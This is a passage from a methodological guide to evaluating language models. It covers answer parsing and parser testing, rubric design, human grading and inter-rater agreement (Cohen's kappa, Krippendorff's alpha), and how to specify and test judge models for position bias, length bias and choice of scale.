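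Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues agree that following a format is an important ability, but argue that it should not distort measurements of knowledge, mathematics or reading. *EuroLLM-22B* suggests testing formatting separately, with benchmarks designed for it such as IFEval, which checks whether models obey explicit instructions. Berriche and colleagues found that none of the designers of their eight cybersecurity benchmarks treated format compliance as an objective.

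For most benchmarks, it seems better not to penalize formatting errors by default. On MATH, the pattern method lowered Llama-3 70B's score by 73.1 points, almost entirely because the parser found no answer. That score would badly mislead someone choosing a model to help with mathematics. The failures would matter to users whose software needed that exact format, but they would learn more from a separate formatting score.

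The instruction may also be at fault. CyberMetric's prompt shows the answer format with a placeholder, and four of the ten models that Berriche and colleagues tested misread it. Gemma-4 copied the placeholder instead of replacing it with an answer. All four models gave valid responses once the auditors removed the placeholder. Strict instructions can also reduce the ability that the benchmark is meant to measure. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues told models to write only the final answer, average accuracy on GSM8K was 43.1%, compared with 73.6% when models could reason first.

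Evaluators can avoid much of the dispute by separately reporting the share of correct answers and the share of responses in the requested format. If the intended use requires both, they can add the share of responses that are both correct and in that format. The prompt then has to state the format clearly, and the parser has to enforce it as stated.

A scoring rule can accept varied answer formats and still count unreadable responses as wrong. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) leaves unreadable responses out of its accuracy figures, even though it found that they gave contradictory answers, buried the answer in thousands of tokens or repeated a character endlessly, and describes these as genuine problems with the models. This is a reason to count the responses as wrong, since a user would get no usable answer from them either.

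### Patterns or a language model

Pattern parsers take little compute and give repeatable results, and anyone can read their rules to find out why a response failed. However, they fail easily when an answer takes an unfamiliar form. A language model handles such answers better, but the evaluators have to record its exact version, prompt and settings, and check the answers it extracts. Berriche and colleagues use one fixed model, prompt and temperature (the setting for randomness) for all extraction and judging in their standardised tests. If the provider withdraws such a model, outsiders can't repeat the extraction, so the evaluators should store every extracted answer.

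A language model used as an extractor may also supply an answer that the response never gave. *Promptception* (2025), a study of how prompts affect models that read images, tried pattern matching first and sent the responses it could not parse to GPT-4o mini, which inferred the most likely intended answer. The study also used one extraction prompt for GPT-4o's responses and another for those of all other models, which could affect how GPT-4o compares with them. A safer design hides the reference answer from the extractor and requires it to quote the words that contain the answer, so that a program can check that they appear in the response.

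Using a model only when the patterns find no answer saves money but leaves many errors. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained a small model to decide whether a response matches the reference answer. On multiple-choice tasks, the pattern method agreed with their reference labels 88.8% of the time. Adding the small model as a fallback raised this to 90.5%, while using it for every response gave 97.7%. The fallback did not run on responses where the patterns had extracted the wrong text. A team that combines the two methods should therefore keep its patterns narrow, so that doubtful cases go to the model.

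Jo and colleagues propose having the tested model extract its own answer. They show it the question and its earlier response, add "Answer:", and let it continue. Scores were 1.2 to 5.0 points higher than with the best extraction rule for each model. In 300 cases where the two methods disagreed, people reading the original reasoning agreed far more often with the new answer. However, the model sometimes gives a different answer from the one it had stated, and it can complete a response that had broken off. The method is therefore part of generation, and evaluators who use it should report it as such.

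### Testing the parser

A good test begins with a collection of difficult responses and the result that the parser should return for each. For the baker's question, it might include these:

| Text of the response | Expected result |
|---|---|
| "Final answer: **$18.00**" | 18 |
| "Final answer: 20. No, I miscounted. Final answer: 18." | 18 |
| "Final answer: -18" | -18, not 18 |
| "The answer is not 20." | No answer found |
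| "Final answer: 18 or 20" | No answer found: conflicting answers |
| "Each tray holds 6, so 3 × 6 =" | No answer found: cut off |

Cases in which the parser should return nothing are easy to forget. *SEPAL* includes them in its tests, for example a "yes" or "no" that appears in the reasoning but does not declare a final answer. Such tests would have exposed Verma's loose rule.

Testing a parser on difficult cases reveals faults but does not show how common they are. To measure that, people have to read a random sample of real responses from each model and write down the final answer each one gives. They should not see the reference answer, because the parser's task is to find the model's answer, right or wrong. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) used 100 outputs per model and found success rates of at least 98%. It sensibly counted a missing value as a success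 when the model had declined to choose. However, a parser that makes no mistakes on a sample of 100 could still fail on about 3% of all responses.

The sample should include responses that scored as correct. In the audit for *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, annotators agreed with the extracted answers in 98.7% of 1,280 cases. For all but one benchmark, however, they reviewed only responses marked incorrect or unreadable, so they couldn't have noticed points awarded by mistake. *LogicSkills* (2026), a benchmark of formal reasoning, sampled both correct and incorrect responses to check a language model that extracted answers. An initial review flagged five of 100 cases, and a person then read those five and ten of the others. In the one clear error, the tested model had revised part of its answer midway and the extractor missed the change. *LogicSkills*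 reports an accuracy of 98–99% for the extractor, but nobody read the other 85 cases a second time.

Evaluators should publish the failure rate for each model, since an average can hide a problem with one of them. In *ABCD* (2026), a study of bias in multiple-choice tests, the first pattern matched more than 95% of the outputs of most models but only about 70–80% for two DeepSeek models, mainly because of formatting issues such as missing spaces.

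When the parser finds no answer, it should record a status such as "no answer found" and a reason, and never silently substitute an answer. *ABCD* chooses a random answer when a model gives none, which earns an undeserved point one time in ten on a question with ten options. The usual parser for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, accepts any standalone capital letter from A to J as a last resort. This includes the pronoun "I", so "I don't know" would count as choosing option I.

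Asking a model again after an unreadable response can also skew the comparison, because that model gets an extra attempt that the others do not. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether models know where cultural norms apply, sent its prompt a second time to three models whose responses were unreadable. None of the new responses was readable, so no model benefited from the extra attempt.

When a test reveals a fault, the team should repair the parser and rerun it on every model's stored responses. SEPAL found that its rule for yes/no questions was too narrow, corrected it in the parser that all its methods shared, and re-scored every affected response. Each of its results files records the parser version that produced it.

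In the invented evaluation, the team reads the 30 responses in which the parser found no answer. Eighteen were cut off before the model reached one, and the other 12 contain a clear answer in a form the parser didn't recognise. The team adds that form and runs the repaired parser on all 600 responses to check whether the new pattern changes any earlier answers. It changes none. The judge marks nine of the 12 recovered answers correct, which raises the score from 420 to 429 out of 600, or from 70.0% to 71.5%. Because this is a bug fix, the evaluation becomes version 1.0.1.

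The 18 cut-off responses still count as incorrect under the rule the team set before the run. If the model had answered all of them correctly, it would have scored 447 out of 600, or 74.5%. The team can't tell from the stored responses how many it would have got right, so they would have to generate new ones with a higher limit.

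## Writing a rubric and running human grading

A program can compare "18" with a reference answer, but people have to judge a letter of advice or a building plan. Two people may well disagree about the same letter, so evaluators have to prevent the disagreements they can and measure the rest. This applies even when a judge model does most of the grading, because evaluators will test the judge model against human verdicts.

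### One overall verdict or a list of criteria

Suppose a shop uses an AI system to answer complaints, and a customer writes that her kettle stopped working 40 days after she bought it. The shop gives refunds for 30 days, and repairs or replaces faulty goods for free for a year. With a *holistic* rubric, a grader reads the system's reply and picks one level, such as "poor", "acceptable" or "excellent". With an *itemised* rubric, the grader checks the reply against separate criteria, and the team calculates the score from the results.

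*Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, finds that itemised rubrics often make verdicts more consistent, because graders make narrower judgements about things they can observe instead of relying on a general impression. Itemised rubrics also show where a response went wrong.

A response can meet every criterion in a rubric and still be poor. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested AI systems on 230 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. They first tried a detailed rubric for each project, but found that some work, particularly in design, could satisfy the rubric and still fall short of professional standards. They switched to having graders compare the AI's work with a professional's work on the same project, using a three-level scale.

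A list works when the team can say in advance what a good response must contain, and levels work better when quality depends on how the parts fit together. A team that is unsure can ask graders for both. If responses with high totals on the list often get a poor overall verdict, the list is missing something.

### Making a vague criterion gradable

"The reply is helpful" is a poor criterion. One grader might reward a friendly tone and another the right remedy, and both would be following the rubric. To make it gradable, the team can ask what the customer needs from the reply and write each need as a statement that a grader can check against the text:

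| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Says that the shop will repair or replace the kettle free of charge | 5 |
| Tells her how to make the claim | 3 |
| Is no longer than 150 words | 2 |

The points are *weights*, and the team should test them on imaginary replies. A long reply that offers the right remedy but doesn't explain how to claim it would score 5, the same as a short reply that explains how to claim the wrong remedy. If the team thinks the customer is better off with the long reply, the weights are wrong. Changing them to 6, 3 and 1 gives the long reply 6 points and the short one 4.

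Changing the weights won't penalize a mistake that the list doesn't mention. A short reply that promises a free repair, explains how to claim it and also offers a refund gets full marks, even though the shop won't pay the refund. The rubric therefore needs a *critical failure*, a fault that overrides the total: "Promises something the shop's policy does not allow: score 0."

Critical failures are also worth counting separately, because a win rate counts all losses equally. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compared work by AI models with work by professionals in 44 occupations. Other experts then reviewed a sample of the tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to the professional. Their most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", but about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic", a category for work that would do serious harm in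 real use, such as giving a wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud.

Even a specific criterion has doubtful cases. The team can settle many of them with *anchors*, example responses that show graders where the boundary lies. For the second criterion in the table, they might be:

| Text of the reply | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Fill in the repair form on our website." | Met | She knows what to do next |
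| "Ring the number on your receipt." | Met | She can find the number |
| "Please get in touch with us about this." | Not met | She has just done so |

Anchors are most useful near the boundary, since graders rarely need help scoring excellent or terrible replies. Each level of a holistic scale needs its own anchors, or one grader will rate a reply "acceptable" when another rates the same reply "excellent".

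Graders also need a "cannot judge" option for when a file won't open or the question requires knowledge they lack. Without it they will guess, and nobody will be able to tell the guesses from considered verdicts. Graders should give a reason whenever they choose this option, so that the team can repair the file or find a better-qualified grader. The team also has to decide before the run how to count responses that nobody can judge, just as it does for unreadable answers.

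Next, two or more people try the rubric on responses from outside the evaluation, and the team rewrites the criteria on which they disagree. The International Network accepts that a team may have to refine its rubric after seeing early outputs, and asks it to record what it changed, why, and how the change affected the results. It also says that evaluators should apply the same criteria, rubrics and graders to every model. A team that changes its rubric halfway through therefore has to grade the earlier responses again.

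### Preparing and instructing the graders

The right graders depend on what the evaluation measures. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* recommends ordinary users for satisfaction or practical usefulness, and domain experts for clinical safety, because other people can't reliably spot subtle but dangerous errors. In the kettle case, somebody who knows the shop's policy should check the remedy, but customers can better judge whether the reply is easy to follow.

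New graders should first grade practice responses whose verdicts the team has already settled, read an explanation of each mistake they make, and then pass a short test. Patwardhan and colleagues required the experts who wrote their tasks to complete a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. Practice responses, like trial items, should come from outside the evaluation.

Graders shouldn't know which model wrote a response, since they may favour one. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but left the style and content alone, because changing them would have changed the work under test. They warn that experts may still have recognised some of the models. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. A team can measure how often graders recognise a model by asking them to guess it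 after each verdict. If they guess much better than chance, the team should compare the verdicts where the guess was right with those where it was wrong.

Each grader should see the responses in a different random order, with the models mixed together. Graders get tired and their standards drift, so if they all grade model A in the morning and model B in the afternoon, the difference between the scores will include any change in how they graded. When graders compare two responses side by side, the software should also randomise which one appears on the left.

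The instructions should list what graders may use, such as a calculator, a search engine or the customer's original message. They should normally forbid chatbots. The review lists exposure to model suggestions as something that can alter graders' behaviour, and a verdict copied from a chatbot is not useful for testing a judge model.

A time limit keeps costs down and gives every response similar attention, but graders may miss errors that take a long time to find. The right limit varies widely between tasks. In GDPval, a comparison took more than an hour on average, and a grader's first review of a task took 109 minutes. It's best to time the graders in the trial run, set the limit well above the typical time and record how long each verdict takes.

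At least two people should grade each response, without discussing it first or seeing each other's verdicts. Otherwise, the more confident grader may persuade the other, and their agreement will be weak evidence that the rubric works. A team that can't grade every response twice can grade a random subset twice and the rest once.

Pay also affects verdicts. Graders who are paid per response have a reason to hurry, and a bonus for agreeing with colleagues encourages them to guess their colleagues' verdicts. Hourly pay avoids both problems. *RideWay* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that use software tools, states that its graders were full-time interns or employees who did the work as part of their jobs. Evaluators should also disclose whether the graders' employer makes any of the models under test, because blinding is less effective when graders can recognise their own company's product.

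### Measuring agreement

In the invented evaluation, two people independently grade the labelled sample of 200 responses:

| | Grader B: correct | Grader B: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A: correct | 130 | 10 | 140 |
| Grader A: incorrect | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

*Percent agreement* is the share of responses to which both graders gave the same verdict, here (130 + 50)/200, or 90%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because graders would often agree by chance. Each grader marked 70% of the responses correct. If they had assigned those verdicts at random, without reading the responses, both would have said "correct" on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of them and "incorrect" on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, for a chance agreement of 58%.

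*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. With pₒ as the observed agreement and pₑ as the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.90 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.76

Chance alone would have left 42 percentage points of disagreement, and the graders eliminated 32 of them, or 76%.

Kappa doesn't show whether one grader is stricter than the other. If A had said "correct" and B "incorrect" in all 20 disputed cases, A would have passed 150 responses and B only 130, but kappa would still be 0.76. The team should publish the whole table because it shows this difference.

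Cohen's kappa compares two graders who have both graded every response. *Krippendorff's alpha* also works with more graders, with missing verdicts, and with scales on which some disagreements are larger than others. It is based on disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if all the verdicts were paired at random. In the invented case these are 10% and about 42.1%, so alpha is also 0.76. On a five-point scale, the team could count a disagreement between 1 and 5 as more serious than one between 4 and 5.

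Small samples make agreement figures uncertain. The two blinded graders in *RideWay* agreed on 78.3% of 23 pairs, with a kappa of 0.658 and an alpha of 0.663. One more disagreement would have lowered percent agreement by more than four points.

### Two evaluations graded by experts

The Remote Labor Index and GDPval both compare an AI system's work with a professional's, and both publish a good deal about their grading:

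| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval |
|---|---|---|
| Graders | Trained workers and subject experts | Experienced professionals from the occupation in question |
| What they see | The brief, its input files, the professional's work and the AI's work | The request, its reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work |
| Verdict | One of three levels, with a written justification | A ranking, with a written justification |
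| Reported agreement | Above 94% | 70.8% |

The Remote Labor Index publishes the wording of its three-level grading scale. At the lowest level, the AI's work is worse than the professional's, so "a reasonable client" would not accept it. At the middle level, it satisfies the brief as well as the professional's work does, and a client would accept it. At the top level, it is also better overall. The headline score, the automation rate, is the share of projects that reach the middle or top level. Graders have a fixed time per project, and Mazeika and colleagues have released the code for the platform that graders use to view the files.

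GDPval's main results come from 220 tasks. Each model attempted every task three times, and three people graded each attempt, giving nine comparisons per task. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) adds that the task writers also wrote detailed rubrics to make the grading more consistent. Patwardhan and colleagues give exact entry requirements for the task writers, including at least four years in the occupation, and describe the graders as "additional occupational experts". They work at OpenAI, so the company was evaluating its own models alongside others, though a competitor's model, Claude Opus 4.1, came first.

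The two agreement figures measure different things, and neither corrects for chance agreement. GDPval scores a grader's verdict as 1 if she prefers the model's work, 0 if she prefers the professional's and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two graders is 1 minus the difference between their scores, so a preference and a tie count as half an agreement. If graders picked the three scores at random and equally often, their average agreement would be 55.6%, so 70.8% is only about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Patwardhan and colleagues consider kappa and alpha less suitable for their data because the three scores have an order, but alpha can account for order.

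The Remote Labor Index's 94% agreement is much higher, but the best AI system completed only 2.5% of the projects when the benchmark appeared in October 2025. Two graders who each passed a random 2.5% would agree 95% of the time, since they would nearly always both say no. The graders may still have agreed on the rare successes, but the percentage alone can't show whether they did. Kappa or a table of verdicts would be more informative. If a system completed 40% of the projects, 94% agreement would be much stronger evidence of consistent grading, because chance agreement on whether a project passes would be only 52% and kappa would be about 0.88.

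Graders also agree less when comparisons are harder. Patwardhan and colleagues found that graders agreed most about the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's. GDPval's lower figure may therefore be due more to close comparisons than to worse grading. A team that repeats an evaluation with better models should expect its graders to disagree more often, even if they are just as careful.

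### Why graders disagree

Low agreement can mean that the graders are careless, that the rubric is vague, or that more than one verdict is reasonable. Each has a different remedy, so it's worth finding the cause before replacing any graders.

Careless graders give inconsistent verdicts, so the team can put some responses in the queue twice, several days apart, and check whether each grader gives the same verdict both times. It can also include a few responses whose correct verdict is obvious, and look for graders who approve two pages of text in ten seconds. If mistakes become more common late in a session, the graders may be tired, and shorter sessions would help more than new staff.

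When the rubric is vague, each grader consistently applies a different rule, and their written reasons usually show this. For example, if the baker's takings are 18 dollars and a response says "18", one grader may write "correct number" and the other "no currency given". The team should then add a rule about units and have people who haven't seen the disputed cases grade new responses. If agreement rises, the rubric caused the disagreement.

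If careful graders with a clear rubric still disagree, the team can show each grader the other's reason and ask whether the other verdict is also reasonable. If they often say yes, the disagreement reflects real ambiguity, which may lie in the question rather than the response. GDPval's graders also rated the requests themselves, and considered 8.28% of the requests in the 220-task set underspecified.

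Graders can agree with each other and still grade badly. If they all prefer longer answers, they will agree even if length has nothing to do with correctness. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* argues that evaluators often learn more from disagreement among experts than from agreement among people who don't know enough to see the relevant distinctions.

### When more than one verdict is reasonable

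*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when graders must choose one label for a response that could reasonably receive several. It calls this condition *rating indeterminacy* and focuses on judge models, which teams usually select by comparing the models' labels with people's.

Suppose the shop's reply begins "As our policy clearly states". A human grader thinks "rude" and "not rude" are both reasonable labels, but has to pick one and picks "not rude". Judge A also accepts both labels but picks "rude". Judge B accepts only "not rude". The usual comparison, which uses only the forced labels, would favour judge B, even though judge A accepts the same labels as the human grader. A shop that wants to block every reply that could reasonably seem rude should choose judge A.

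Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial language models as judges on 11 existing rating tasks. They compared the usual forced-choice method, in which a grader picks one label, with *response sets*, in which a grader selects every label that seems reasonable. The judge selected using forced-choice labels performed up to 31% worse than the judge selected using response sets.

An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), describes the experiments in detail. It tests eight judges on two practical jobs, deciding which outputs to block and estimating how common a property is. On a task about whether summaries were fluent, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored best on one measure of agreement with forced labels, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimate of the share of fluent summaries. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points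 to the error. On another task, the same judge came first on both agreement with forced labels and the practical test, so forced labels don't always lead to the wrong choice.

The raters in these datasets had given only forced labels, so the researchers couldn't observe which other labels they would have accepted. They modelled this by varying the probability that a rater who chose the negative label (say, "not fluent") would also have accepted the positive one. The gaps grew as this probability rose. The 31% is an extreme result from a partly simulated experiment, so a team can't assume its own judge is off by that much. The mechanism is still a good reason to collect better labels.

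The simplest remedy is a well-defined "maybe" label for responses that could reasonably go either way. It should be separate from "cannot judge", which means the grader lacks something she needs. Where a "maybe" isn't practical, graders can select every reasonable label, though this takes more thought per response. A team that already has forced labels doesn't need to relabel everything. In the experiments, labelling 100 responses both ways was enough to select judges almost as good as those chosen with complete response sets.

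This approach suits questions of tone or taste better than questions of fact. If two pharmacists disagree about whether a patient can safely take two drugs together, the team shouldn't record both answers as reasonable. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* recommends stricter review in such cases, with outside verification where possible. The invented evaluation also has right and wrong answers, so its 20 disputed responses go to adjudication. Until those are resolved, the share of correct responses in the labelled sample could be anywhere from 65% to 75%.

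### What to keep

An outsider who wants to check the human grading needs more than the final labels. For each verdict in the labelled sample, the team could store an entry like this one:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Response | Labelled sample, number 137 |
| Rubric version | 1.1.0 |
| Instructions | Version 1.0.2, with all anchors and practice responses |
| Grader | G2 |
| Verdict before discussion | Incorrect |
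| Reason | "Gives the takings for a week. The question asks about one day." |
| Time spent | 3 minutes 40 seconds |

The instructions should be the complete text that graders saw, not a summary. Each grader's pseudonym, such as "G2", has to stay the same across all responses so that an outsider can find out whether one grader was unusually strict. The team can describe the graders' qualifications, pay and employer for the group as a whole. *RideWay* describes its graders' employment in the paper and leaves their names, payment details and contact information out of the released files.

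If the graders later change a verdict, the team should add the new one as a separate entry. If the team had instead overwritten the 20 disputed verdicts in the invented evaluation, the files would show 100% agreement and a kappa of 1.

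## Specifying a judge model

A judge model's name is not enough to identify the judge. The same model can grade the same response differently if the team changes the prompt, the amount of reasoning it may do or the code that reads its verdict. An outsider who wants to repeat the grading needs all of these settings:

| Setting | What to record |
|---|---|
| Model | The provider, the exact model ID and the service that ran it |
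| Access dates | The first and last day of grading |
| Sampling | Temperature and any other randomness settings, or "not sent" |
| Reasoning | The effort level, or "off" |
| Length limit | The maximum number of tokens, and whether reasoning counts towards it |
| Prompt | The complete text, with the places where the item and response go |
| Rubric and reference answer | The version of each, and whether the judge saw them |
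| Output format | For example, a last line that contains only "correct" or "incorrect" |
| Verdict parser | The version of the code that reads that line |
| Votes | How many times the judge graded each response, and how the team combined the verdicts |
| Retries and fallback | When to ask again, and what to record if there is still no readable verdict |

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, published most of these settings for five judges that compared pairs of chatbot responses. Three of the five models don't accept a temperature setting, so Han and Kim listed it as "not sent", which is better than recording a supposed default that the provider might change. Each judge also graded 500 of the pairs three times, and repeatability varied. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reached the same result every time on all of them, while GPT-6 Luna did so on only 80.7%.

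Reasoning effort is an easily overlooked part of a judge's specification. Luna ran with reasoning switched off, and two of the Anthropic judges ran with low effort. Luna's verdicts were much further from those of human voters than any other judge's, but Han and Kim can't tell whether the model or the setting caused this. The output length limit matters for judges as it does for tested models. In a trial run, a limit of 300 tokens cut off some of the judges' outputs, so the researchers raised it to at least 1,024, and to 5,120 for two judges to leave room for reasoning.

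### Why "latest" breaks the trail

An *alias* is a model name that the provider can redirect to another version. Google's *Continuing to bring you our latest models* introduced a "-latest" alias for each model family, which always points to the newest version. A score record that lists the judge as "gemini-flash-latest" can therefore refer to different judge models on different days. If Google redirects the alias during a run, two models will each grade part of the evaluation.

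A team that calls a judge model by an alias may be unable to find out afterwards which version it used. A developer describes trying to identify the version behind an alias in a post on Google's forum, *Gemini-flash-latest on Vertex AI*. The data returned with each response only repeated the alias. The developer then sent seven prompts to the alias and to two known versions at temperature 0. One version's text matched the alias's on five prompts and the other's on four, so the test didn't identify the model.

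The form of a model ID doesn't reliably show whether it is an alias. Google's *model versions* lists "gemini-2.0-flash" as an alias for "gemini-2.0-flash-001". According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias but "claude-sonnet-4-6" is a fixed version, because the company changed its naming scheme between the two. The team therefore has to check the provider's documentation and record the fixed version's ID.

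A judge model's behaviour can change even when its ID is fixed. Anthropic keeps a model's weights constant but may update the software around it, such as the safety classifiers and sampling logic, and says this occasionally causes small differences in behaviour. Access dates let an outsider check whether such an update could explain a discrepancy. Providers also retire models, so Han and Kim released every verdict from their five judges.

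### Three ways to ask for a verdict

In *single-response grading*, the judge sees one response and gives it a verdict or a score. This suits evaluations of how often a model is right or whether its work is good enough. Adding another model to the evaluation requires only one new verdict or score per item.

In *pairwise comparison*, the judge sees two responses to the same item and picks the better one. This is useful when quality is hard to express as a number, as with essay style. However, the better response may still be bad. The number of comparisons also grows quickly as models are added, since ten models form 45 pairs on every item.

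In *reference-based grading*, the judge also receives a reference answer. This works best when there is only one right answer, even if it can be written in many ways. The judge in the invented evaluation uses this method, grading one response at a time.

The information given to a judge can matter more than the choice of judge. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a system that had to answer a question about the cost of adding a second floor to a house, using three passages it had retrieved. The system replied that the passages didn't contain enough information. A judge given only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the judge was also given the passages, it found that one of them included a price per square foot.

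The researchers tested how well three judge models could tell whether a source document supported a claim. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. Without the document, the judges' balanced accuracy (the average of their success rates on supported and unsupported claims, where 50% is chance) was between 56.5% and 58.7%. With the document, it was between 77.5% and 79.5%.

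A reference answer is a poor substitute for the source when many answers are acceptable. In a test on news summaries, Kumar and colleagues found that showing the judge the article raised its precision, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain. The judge may have treated harmless differences from the reference as errors. A reference did help on questions with a single answer. For the kettle complaint, the judge should see the shop's policy, and adding a reference reply could make its judgments worse.

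### The two-order test

In pairwise comparison, a judge may favour a response because it comes first or second. To measure this *position bias*, the team runs every comparison twice, with the responses in the opposite order the second time. Suppose that a judge compares 100 pairs and may also declare a tie:

| Result over the two orders | Pairs |
|---|---|
| The same response wins both times | 78 |
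| The same position wins both times | 12 |
| A tie in one order only | 6 |
| A tie in both orders | 4 |

This judge has a strict reversal rate of 12%, a total disagreement rate of 18% and an overall consistency of 82%, as defined in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026). All four counts are worth publishing, because a reader who sees only "12% reversed" might assume that the other 88% were consistent. The four judges in that study reversed between 24% and 53% of their verdicts when they couldn't choose a tie.

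Even accurate judge models can change their verdicts when the order of the two answers is reversed. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested eight main judge models on several sets of human-labelled comparisons. MiniMax-M2.7 was the most accurate judge on one set, but reversing the order changed 14.7% of its verdicts on another, LLMBar, which contains 419 pairs designed to mislead judges. The much smaller Qwen3-1.7B changed 32.0% of its verdicts on LLMBar.

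Another common measure is how far the first position's share of wins is from 50%. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) found gaps across 21 judges ranging from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. A small gap doesn't guarantee consistent verdicts. If six of the 12 reversals in the table favoured the first position and six the second, they would cancel out in this measure, even though the order would have decided all 12 comparisons.

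Position bias also depends on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of only 4.1 points in Norman and colleagues' test on chatbot conversations. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested it on summaries and found 908 pairs where its verdict depended on the order. It chose whichever response came second in 794 of those pairs and whichever came first in just one. A team therefore has to run the test on its own items. Harder items may produce more reversals. In Norman and colleagues' study, the median reversal rate was 9% on chatbot conversations and 17% on a harder benchmark with objectively correct answers.

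Repeating the comparison in the same order won't reveal position bias, because a judge that always chose the first response would be perfectly repeatable. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 out of 1 for repeatability but had the largest position bias of the 21 judges.

The team has to decide in advance how to score verdicts that change when the two responses swap places. Han and Kim count a win only if the same response wins in both orders, and treat everything else as a tie. This seems reasonable, since the judge has shown no stable preference, although many ties will bring the two models' scores closer together. Running each comparison once, in a random order, takes half as many judge calls. It removes the average advantage of either position, but the team won't know which verdicts depended on the order.

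Single-response grading has a milder version of the problem, because a rubric lists its score options and criteria in some order. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) examines whether judges favour score options because of their position in the list. Its remedy is to grade each response several times, rotating the options so that every score appears equally often in every position. The same method works for the order of criteria.

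### Length

Judges may also favour longer responses, but recent studies differ on how much. Norman and colleagues found that the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length between the two responses was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. Yang and colleagues added harmless padding to responses and measured how often this affected the verdict. Their bias measure was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models.

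The padding test is better evidence of length bias than a correlation across ordinary responses, because padding changes little besides length, while the correlation mixes length with quality. If the longer responses in a benchmark happened to be slightly worse, a judge could prefer length and still show no correlation. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested fifteen judges and found a strong length bias in cheap ones and none in the most capable ones, so a judge's price or reputation offers some guidance. But a padding test on a few dozen responses is easy to run, so there's no need to rely on either.

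### How elaborate should the prompt be?

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, compared five ways to prompt a judge. They used four benchmarks that experts had graded: school essays, chatbots' responses to harmful requests, written answers about biology, and attempts by AI agents to order DNA through a supplier's software. The table shows the average distance between the grades of one judge, GPT-4.1, and the experts' grades, as a percentage of the scale:

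| Method | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology answers | DNA orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric: one prompt with the whole rubric | 13.4% | 9.8% | 12.0% | 3.8% |
| Metaprompting: a model first rewrites the rubric in more detail | 13.1% | 43.6% | 12.9% | 13.3% |
| List of items: a separate request for each required element | – | – | 14.4% | 8.6% |
| Criteria decomposition: a model splits the rubric into weighted parts | 13.6% | 23.5% | – | – |
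| DSPy: software rewrites the prompt to reduce errors on synthetic examples | 20.2% | 46.9% | 12.2% | 18.8% |

The single rubric did much better than the alternatives on harmful requests and DNA orders. On essays and biology answers, at least one elaborate method came within a point of it. The RAND report's headline result is that the single rubric reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points, but this compares GPT-4.1 and similar models with two weaker baseline judges, on harmful requests and DNA orders only. The baseline judges also used the single rubric, so the reduction reflects better models, and the evidence for a simple prompt comes from the comparison between methods.

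Claude 3.5 Haiku was one exception. Its error on biology answers fell from 26.3% to 15.5% when it checked one item at a time, and Dev and colleagues suggest that smaller models struggle with many criteria in one prompt. They think DSPy did badly because it fitted the prompt too closely to the synthetic examples. But with DSPy, four of the five judges had the same error on DNA orders, 18.8%. That would be a strange coincidence if each was really grading, and they may all have returned the same default grade. The raw outputs would show whether they did.

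The study also used older models, none of which reasoned before answering. Its advice to start with a single rubric is still sensible, because a simple prompt is cheaper to run and easier to record. The rubric can still be itemised, as it was for the biology answers. A team that wants a more elaborate setup should first show that the setup reduces errors on the team's own task.

### Choosing a scale

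A judge can use two verdicts or a hundred. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six models score the same 150 items on three scales. They compared the average human and model scores with an *intraclass correlation*, which is 1 when the scores are identical and, unlike an ordinary correlation, falls if one group consistently scores higher than the other:

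| Scale | Agreement between people and models |
|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 |

The 0–5 scale did best overall, but not on every benchmark. On open-ended questions from MT-Bench, 0–10 came first with 0.570, compared with 0.517 for 0–5. With only 25 items from each benchmark, chance could account for some of these reversals. The choice of judge mattered more than the choice of scale. On the 0–5 scale, agreement with people ranged from 0.596 for Mistral-7B to 0.816 for GPT-4o. Changing the temperature had little effect on the two models that Li and colleagues tested.

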